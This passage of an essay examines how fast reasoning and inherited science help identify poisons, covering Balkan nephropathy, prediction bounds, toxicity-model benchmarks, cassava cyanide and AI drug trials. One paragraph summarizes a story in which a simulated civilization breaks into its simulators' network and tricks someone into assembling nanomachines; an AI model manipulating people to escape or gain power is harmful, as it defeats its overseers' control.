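The patients' DNA contained the missing evidence. Enzymes in the body turn aristolochic acid into a compound that attaches to DNA, mostly to adenine, one of its four bases. Chemists call the attached fragment a *DNA adduct*. Cells repair this adduct poorly, so it can remain in the kidney for decades after the last dose. Researchers can detect tiny amounts by labeling the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, a method that chemists introduced in the early 1980s.

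By 2010, researchers had found these adducts in kidneys from Balkan patients, but not in people with other chronic kidney diseases or in people from unaffected areas with the same type of cancer. With this test, investigators could learn what patients had consumed long ago without relying on memory or samples of old bread.

A second test showed that the poison had probably caused the cancers. When a cell copies DNA with one of these adducts, it tends to replace the adenine with thymine, another of the four letters. This substitution made up 78% of the single-letter changes in *TP53*, a gene that normally helps prevent tumors, in tumors from Croatian and Bosnian patients. It is rare in other cancers of the urinary tract, but the poison also causes it in rodents and in cells in the laboratory.

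Together, the two tests connected the animal experiments with patients, on whom nobody could experiment. They are stronger evidence about the cancer than about the kidney failure, because the mutation helps explain why a tumor grows but not why a kidney slowly shrinks. The best evidence about the kidney failure is still the similarity between the Belgian and Balkan patients' kidneys, along with the animal experiments.

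### Remaining disagreements

Pepeljnjak and Šegvić Klarić doubt that birthwort poison reached people through bread. In the Croatian villages they surveyed, farmers harvest wheat in mid-July, when birthwort is still immature. All 40 residents they questioned made their bread from flour of unknown origin, because people there exchange their wheat for flour at a mill. People in unaffected villages do the same, so contaminated flour should have spread the disease more widely. The researchers also cite tests of food and urine from three affected families, which detected ochratoxin but no aristolochic acid.

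Recent food and urine samples can't show what people ate 20 or 30 years earlier. In another survey, 90% of patients remembered birthwort as common in the fields at that time, and farmers have since used more herbicide. The objection about the mill is harder to answer, but the adducts show that patients took in the poison somehow, even if bread was not the only source. Researchers have found the same adducts in Romanian kidney cancer patients from outside the affected area, and they don't know where the poison came from there either.

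Pepeljnjak and Šegvić Klarić also mention a Bulgarian study that found the typical mutations in only 10% of 90 patients. But that study tested blood, and the mutations arise in the tumor. In *Renal Apoptosis in Male Rats Induced by Extensive Dietary Exposure to Ochratoxins* (2025), Mantle, Upadhyay and colleagues consider the cause of the disease unsettled and continue to study ochratoxin. But they acknowledge that the tumors their rats developed inside the kidney don't explain the patients' tumors in the urinary passages.

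It is also unclear why so few people fall ill. Even at the Brussels clinic, only 10% to 20% of patients developed the kidney disease. Differences in dose and in the enzymes that process the poison may explain this. Ochratoxin could also add to the harm, since rats given both poisons had more of the adducts than rats given aristolochic acid alone.

### How long the harm lasts

Aristolochic acid has harmed many people outside the Balkans. At least 39% of people in Taiwan took herbal products containing it between 1997 and 2003, when the government banned the main ones. In *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma*, Jhuang, Chiu and colleagues (2023) used national records to follow about 750,000 people aged 40 to 79. Those who had taken more than 150 milligrams of the acid had 2.2 times the risk of this cancer compared with those who had taken almost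 none.

Their risk began to fall only in 2011, which the researchers count as the seventh year after the ban. In three groups of people aged 40 to 59, the delay was seven to nine years, while the risk in older people did not clearly change. These figures are rough, because only 89 people in the highest exposure group developed the cancer. They also measure how long the risk takes to fall after people stop taking the poison, which may differ from the time between a first dose and a tumor.

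In the Balkans, farmers who sprayed herbicides to protect their wheat may have reduced their families' exposure without knowing it. Croatian patients died at an average age of about 45 in the 1960s, but at about 69 between 1991 and 2002. Better treatment for kidney failure could also explain much of this increase.

| Waiting for | Period | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | 1950s to 1969 | Ivić suspected the weed |
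| An instrument | 1969 to the early 1980s | Chemists learned to detect tiny numbers of adducts |
| New cases | 1969 to 1993 | The Belgian women fell ill |
| An intervention | 2003 to 2011 | Cancer risk in Taiwan began to fall after the ban |

The table leaves out the years after 1993, when researchers had the idea, the instrument and the Belgian cases, but still had to collect kidneys from Balkan patients and test them.

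### Which waits could a fast reasoner have shortened?

A fast reasoner would probably have saved the most time where people had useful information but didn't act on it. In Yunnan, the season, the clusters and the equal risk to unrelated family members all suggested that the cause was something households ate or drank in summer. An average of 21 people a year died between 1990 and 2005. If a warning about unfamiliar mushrooms had been as effective in 1990 as it was in 2006, it would have prevented about 15 deaths a year.

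The reasoner could also have avoided some of the wait for new cases. In 2005, it could have asked people to collect every kind of wild mushroom near the affected villages and test each on mice. Testing fifty kinds on ten mice each would have required 500 mice and about a week of observation. This might have identified *Trogia venenata* before the next summer, without any more human deaths. The plan could have failed if the dose was too low or if collectors missed the mushroom, which took the team three or four hours to find.

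In the 1980s, a reasoner that had read Ivić's paper could have suggested looking for adducts in Balkan patients' kidneys. A positive result would have settled much of the question about 20 years earlier. It might have led governments to ban the herbs before the Belgian women and millions of people in Taiwan took them.

The best counterargument is that these ideas look obvious only because we know the answers. In 1990, a reasoner that knew everything in print about poisonous mushrooms would have had reason to doubt that mushrooms were causing the deaths in Yunnan. Nobody had described this species or knew of a poisonous one in its genus, and the deaths didn't resemble any known mushroom poisoning. In 1970, Ivić's paper offered one of many theories about the Balkan disease, and a reasoner would have had to decide which ones deserved years of laboratory work. Someone also had to visit the villages,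 question the families and collect the kidneys, and faster thinking would have done little to speed this up.

Researchers with good instruments can also fail to find a cause. *Endemic Nephropathy Around the World* (Gifford, Gifford and colleagues, 2016) describes an epidemic of kidney disease in Sri Lanka that doctors first recognized in the early 1990s. By recent estimates it had killed almost 20,000 people, and nobody had established the cause, although researchers had far better instruments than Ivić did. Suspected causes include heat, farm chemicals, metals and genes, possibly in combination. Aristolochic acid leaves an unusual mark that lasts for decades, but heat and dehydration may not leave such specific evidence.

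Balkan villagers could have acted before anyone knew the cause. Cleaning their grain, keeping it dry and finding another source of water would have dealt with the weed, the mold and the coal at once. This is probably the strongest argument for fast reasoning over waiting, because each measure is fairly safe and useful for other reasons. But villagers would have had to keep these measures up for decades without seeing any benefit, and people may have been slow to adopt protection against konzo because its harm was less visible.

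A reasoner also couldn't have found out quickly whether the measures worked. Tests of flour could soon have shown whether it still contained the poison, but not whether fewer people would fall ill. The adducts wouldn't have helped much, because they stay in the kidney long after exposure ends. The Taiwanese figures suggest that even if villagers had stopped eating the poison the day Ivić published his paper, their risk of cancer might not have begun to fall until about 1976.

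## Predicting danger without trying it

Investigators in Yunnan and the Balkans began with people who were already ill or dead. It would be much better to recognize a poison before anyone ate it. A good enough reasoner might often do this, because it could learn far more than people do from the same evidence.

### An ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that covers every rule a computer program could follow. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that predict badly lose weight, and the predictor combines the forecasts of the rest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects this method with Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's rule of keeping every theory that fits the evidence. One of Epicurus's followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. The observer should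 keep poison, disease and violence in mind as possible causes until someone takes a closer look.

Suppose the predictor has to forecast an endless series of yes-or-no results. Call the true rule behind them μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability of "yes" and the true probability, and square it. According to Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff later proved that the expected total of these squares is less than

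K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

For a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, this limit on the total error is about 35, even if the series never ends. A completely wrong forecast adds 1 to the total, and a 50% forecast of something certain adds a quarter. The predictor can therefore expect at most 34 completely wrong forecasts, or 138 of these 50% forecasts. That is few, given that 100 bits can distinguish more than 10³⁰ rules. Hutter also gives a limit on the number of wrong guesses, which is about 69 on average if chance plays no part in the results, leaving out a constant that depends on the programming language.

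The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose a food is harmless for some particular number of meals, around a million, and deadly after that. A program for this world is only about 20 bits longer than one for a food that is always harmless, because writing down the number takes roughly 20 bits. Both programs fit all the early meals equally well, and the predictor gives the shorter one about a million times as much weight. It therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to the first deadly meal being safe. This error adds only about 1 to the total, so the bound still holds.

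The bound also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. A wrong forecast about a lethal root counts the same as a wrong forecast about rain, and the predictor can die from the first of the 34 large errors that the bound allows. Finally, the bound covers only results that the predictor sees. If the predictor never eats the root, its false beliefs about the root don't count as errors.

Prior knowledge lowers the bound. If a textbook already supplies 80 of the 100 bits, the remaining 20 limit the total error to about 7. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the related question of how much error is still to come once the predictor has seen some of the data.

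### How much can a few pictures show?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about how much a civilization could learn from very little data. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers notice that each second, one star brightens or dims. After seven weeks they have about four million bits of data, and the changes stop for ten years. Physicists work out that the data may show objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures, ten years apart, let them infer much of the physics of that space, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

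Much later, the people on Earth conclude that the senders are rather slow-witted beings whose computers are running this Earth as a simulation. They get into the senders' network and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days of the senders' time and half a billion years of Earth's.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. He accepts that a new bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it gives no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. But 30 bits could still be enough to pick out one possibility in a billion.

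Most of a newcomer's observations are far less informative than this limit allows. Suppose a root is equally likely to be harmless or to kill one eater in 1,000. A single meal then provides, on average, about 1/2,000 of a bit of information about which kind it is. A photograph of the root contains millions of bits, but they help only if the root's appearance is related to whether it is poisonous.

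In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that many theories would fit the same few frames. The apple might accelerate because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times as hard. They don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a shield against the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. More video wouldn't replace this equipment, because a 21st frame adds hardly anything once the first 20 have shown a constant acceleration. Titotal's two example pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made without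 either theory of gravity.

One counterargument is that a picture can contain more than enough data to single out a law of physics, because the picture can contain megabytes while the law might take less than a kilobyte to write down. This argument works only if few other programs of similar length would produce the same picture.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says an AI would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading theory. titotal grants that an AI could think of the idea that masses attract, and that with the same experiments it could do the science much faster than people did. His main point is that it couldn't know which theory was right. A suspicion may be enough for a newcomer with other food, because it loses little by refusing one root. But for almost any unfamiliar food, a good reasoner can think of a theory on which that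 food is deadly. If it refuses all such foods, it starves, so it needs evidence that distinguishes between the theories.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei guesses that five things can limit the value of extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, inherent complexity, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. In some complex systems, such as three stars orbiting one another, tiny differences grow until nobody can predict what the system will do. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in such chaos that people have missed, but couldn't recover the information that the chaos makes unpredictable. The constraints from people include laws and ethics, such as the rules that prevent researchers from feeding someone a suspected poison.

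Even so, Amodei expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing living things, and that people could have made many of them sooner. CRISPR, now a common tool for editing genes, comes from a bacterial defense system that biologists have known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way. Similarly, in the Balkan case, researchers could have looked for traces of birthwort poison in patients' DNA years before they did.

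Amodei is very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one. If the design of each two-year animal study depends on the result of the previous one, three studies take at least six years, however quickly they are planned. His estimate of tenfold progress comes from examples of delayed discoveries, which are easier to recognize in hindsight. But the estimate seems plausible for problems where the data already exist or are quick to collect.

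### Predicting poison from structure

Drug companies try to predict harm from a compound's chemical structure. Programs learn from compounds that researchers have tested on cells, animals or patients, then estimate how dangerous other compounds are. A common score is the probability that a program rates a random harmful compound as more dangerous than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1.

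In the 2015 Tox21 Data Challenge, programs learned from about 12,000 compounds and then predicted how 647 others would do in twelve laboratory tests related to human toxicity. The winner scored 0.846. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of several later methods scored 0.844 on the original test. The general-purpose language model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.703 without any training on the task. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so its score is a poor guide to what AI can do now. But ten years of new methods for this task made little difference to the best score, which suggests that more computing alone won't help much.

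Programs that predict toxicity do worse on compounds unlike those they were trained on. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) compared about 20 programs. The top-ranked one was right about 79% of the time when the test compounds were chosen at random, and 75% when they were newer than its training compounds. Accuracy can look good simply because most test compounds are harmless, so the researchers prefer a stricter score where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. That score fell from 0.48 to 0.34.

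Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, found a similar pattern. Their program averaged 0.86 on the ranking score for the quarter of test compounds most like its training data, and 0.77 for the quarter least like them. The program can also withhold a prediction, much like a learner that must say "I don't know" to avoid a fatal mistake. With a target of 95% reliability, it left about 80% of compounds undecided when predicting whether they were poisonous to swallow.

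Researchers have less data on harms that take longer to appear. *MolSafeEval* (2026) labels 21,465 molecules for harm to the heart but only 2,305 for cancer. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a compound blocks an important channel in heart cells, whereas a cancer test on rodents typically takes two years. For harm to fertility and unborn children, *Multi-task deep learning models for mechanism-based prediction of developmental and reproductive toxicity* uses an outside test set of 91 results, 75 of them harmful, so a program that called everything harmful would be right 82% of the time.

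*A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* describes studies that predicted liver damage with accuracies from 63% to 98%. The studies used different data and tests, so the highest figure doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. Even traditional tests on animals or cells fail to detect up to 40–45% of cases of liver damage that later appear in patients, according to Evangelista, Nelson and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Learning-Based Models to Predict Drug-Induced Liver Injury*.

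Predictions like these would help a newcomer, but not enough. Suppose 20 of 100 unfamiliar plants are poisonous, and a program correctly classifies 80% of the poisonous ones and 80% of the safe ones. It would classify 68 plants as safe, four of which are poisonous. A newcomer who ate ten plants chosen at random from the original 100 would have a 90% chance of eating at least one poisonous kind. Choosing only from the 68 would reduce this to 48%. The newcomer would also have to specify which compounds the program should judge. A root contains a great many, and a newcomer without a laboratory doesn't know what they are.

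### Recognizing a known danger

Identifying a species can remove the need to work out its chemistry, because other people may have recorded whether it is safe. In 2023, researchers in Melbourne published a test of three phone apps on photographs of 78 mushrooms. The best app correctly identified 49% of the mushrooms and 44% of the poisonous ones. AI image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

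A better program still can't use features that are missing from the photograph. The swollen base of a death cap, one of the deadliest mushrooms, is often underground, and a picture of a bare root doesn't show the leaves and flowers that would help identify the plant. A careful reasoner would ask for more pictures, or for the print that a mushroom's spores leave on paper.

Even a correct name is useful only if someone has recorded the species' effects. In Yunnan in 2004, a perfect identification program could only have classified the deadly mushroom as an unknown species from a group with no known poisonous members, which villagers might have found reassuring.

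### Three newcomers and a cassava root

How well someone can predict the danger of eating cassava depends heavily on their knowledge of chemistry and their instruments. Suppose three newcomers, all fast reasoners, each find the root in a place where nobody can tell them about it. The first knows no chemistry. The second has read a chemistry textbook that covers common plant poisons but doesn't mention cassava. The third has read the same book and has a simple kit for detecting cyanide.

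The poison forms in two steps when something breaks the root's cells and lets an enzyme reach the linamarin:

linamarin + water → glucose + acetone cyanohydrin

acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

The first step requires the enzyme at ordinary temperatures. The second step can happen without an enzyme if the mash is warm and not too acidic. A gram of linamarin can release about 109 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide. Because hydrogen cyanide boils at 26 °C, much of it escapes into warm air.

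The first newcomer can notice that some roots taste bitter, that pests avoid them, and that people vomit a few hours after eating them. It may also find that grating and soaking reduce the bitterness. It could guess that two ingredients in the root combine when the cells break, but the same observations also fit other theories, such as air destroying the poison or water carrying it away. None of these observations would lead it to expect paralysis after several weeks. Taste also gives too little warning, because even the "sweet" varieties contain up to 100 parts per million of cyanide, ten times the recommended limit, according to Alitubeera and colleagues.

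The second newcomer can compare the bitter root with a list of known plant poisons and choose a preparation that should work against several of them: grate the root, soak it, throw away the water, dry the pulp in the sun and cook it. It also knows not to boil the root whole, since that would destroy the enzyme. But it can't tell how much poison is left. The most poisonous varieties contain up to 2,000 parts per million, so a cook has to remove 99.5% to reach the limit of 10. A method that removed 97%, as some Amazonian methods do, would leave 60. The newcomer also can't tell when a drought has made its usual method inadequate.

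The third newcomer can measure the cyanide left in the flour. It seals a little flour in a bottle with water, the enzyme and a strip of yellow paper. Cyanide gas turns the paper brown, and by the next day the newcomer can compare the color with a chart. Alitubeera and colleagues report that people with little training can use this kind of kit. The newcomer could test 20 recipes overnight without tasting any, and repeat the test whenever the weather or the source of the roots changed.

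| Hazard | No chemistry | Textbook chemistry | Chemistry and test kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting hours after eating bitter roots | Learns after someone is ill | Suspects poison beforehand | Measures cyanide beforehand |
| Mild-tasting roots with too much cyanide | Probably misses it | Suspects it but can't measure it | Finds it overnight |
| A recipe that fails in a drought | Learns after people are ill | Can't tell when it fails | Finds it overnight |
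| Konzo, the paralysis that follows weeks of poor food | Learns from later cases | May prevent it by removing cyanide | Can check that little cyanide is left |
| A slow poison missing from the textbook | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The kit measures how much cyanide is present, but not how harmful that amount is. To interpret a reading of 60 parts per million, the newcomer needs to know that the recommended limit is 10, and people set that limit using what they had learned about cyanide from its victims. Without the limit, a newcomer with a kit could still remove as much cyanide as possible, which would be sensible if fuel, time and water were plentiful.

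### Speed and inherited science

All three newcomers think equally fast, so the differences between them come from science and equipment that other people developed. An ordinary cook with the textbook and the kit would be safer than the first newcomer. Like a mentor, the textbook passes on what others have learned. Its chapter on cyanide summarizes more than two centuries of experiments, including early ones by chemists who tasted what they made. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, the Swedish chemist who first isolated hydrogen cyanide, described its taste.

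A newcomer who reasons faster can get more out of the same book, because they would check every page against every observation. An ordinary reader might know about plant enzymes and about cyanide without connecting either to a bitter root. In late 2026, an AI system trained on much of what people have written is far more like the second newcomer than the first, and it can write instructions for building the kit.

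A fast reasoner might also work out facts that aren't in the textbook. Physicists have known the basic laws that govern chemical reactions for about a century, but using them to predict how large molecules react takes enormous amounts of computing. With unlimited computing, the second newcomer could probably work out from linamarin's structure how it breaks down, even if no chemist had ever seen it happen. Given a complete description of a human body, it might predict the paralysis too. This is the best reason to think that computing limits today's predictions of toxicity. But nobody has such a description, and collecting one would take a huge number of measurements. The newcomer would also need an instrument to detect linamarin in the root.

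### Why small doses and waiting are not enough

A newcomer without chemistry or instruments can use a field edibility test. In the version in US Army survival manuals, the tester touches part of a plant to the skin and lips, then holds a small piece in the mouth. If nothing burns or itches, the tester swallows it and waits eight hours. If there are still no ill effects, the tester eats a quarter of a cup, prepared the same way, and waits another eight hours. If this also causes no ill effects, that part of the plant counts as safe under the manuals' procedure. The manuals include a warning against using the test on mushrooms.

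The method works for a poison that irritates the mouth or causes nausea soon after a small dose, because a careful tester often gets a warning before eating enough to die. But the waits after the first swallow total 16 hours, and a tester who feels well at the end of them has learned almost nothing about slower harms. Konzo takes weeks to appear, and birthwort poison can take decades to cause kidney failure or cancer.

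Some poisons do harm only when people keep eating them, so waiting longer after the same small meal wouldn't solve this. A quarter of a cup of cassava flour from the batch that poisoned people in Uganda would contain about 2.6 milligrams of potential cyanide, assuming it weighs 30 grams. Someone who lived on that flour and ate 400 grams a day would take in about 35 milligrams daily. The test therefore uses less than a tenth of one day's dose, and the tester might feel fine.

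To test for konzo by eating, the newcomer would have to live on cassava root for several weeks with little protein, risking the harm the test was meant to prevent. A similar test for a cancer that takes 20 years to appear would last much of an adult life. Reasoning faster wouldn't shorten these waits without an early sign of danger, such as the reading from a cyanide kit.

### A drug found with AI

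Drug developers face the same problem in judging whether a new compound is safe and useful. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. The company says this early stage took about 18 months, far less than usual.

Testing has taken much longer. In an earlier trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest daily dose could then breathe out 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhea. The result was promising, but the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that people have for years.

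On September 9, 2026, Insilico announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Waiting for the disease to progress accounts for only roughly a quarter to a third of the expected time. Trials of drugs for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, because the scarring develops slowly. Regulators then typically take six months to a year to review the results. That leaves one to two and a half years for finding patients, running the hospitals' part of the trial and analyzing the data. Even if every patient enrolled on the first day and regulators approved the drug on the last, the trial would still take about a year.

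Amodei thinks that regulation adds unnecessary delay, but he attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, and finding them takes time. Approval can be much faster when a treatment works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that two months would have been enough. But people catch and recover from COVID within weeks, so researchers could soon compare vaccinated people with others. A drug for slow scarring would take longer to show results.

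A fast reasoner could shorten the wait for rentosertib's successors by designing drugs with larger effects, or by finding a blood test that predicts the later decline in breathing. It could also complete the regulatory paperwork in seconds. It would help less with finding rare harms. If 300 patients take a drug for a year and none has a particular serious reaction, the risk in that year could still be up to 1%, by the rule of three. If regulators approved the drug sooner, after observing fewer patients, more of these reactions would first appear after approval.
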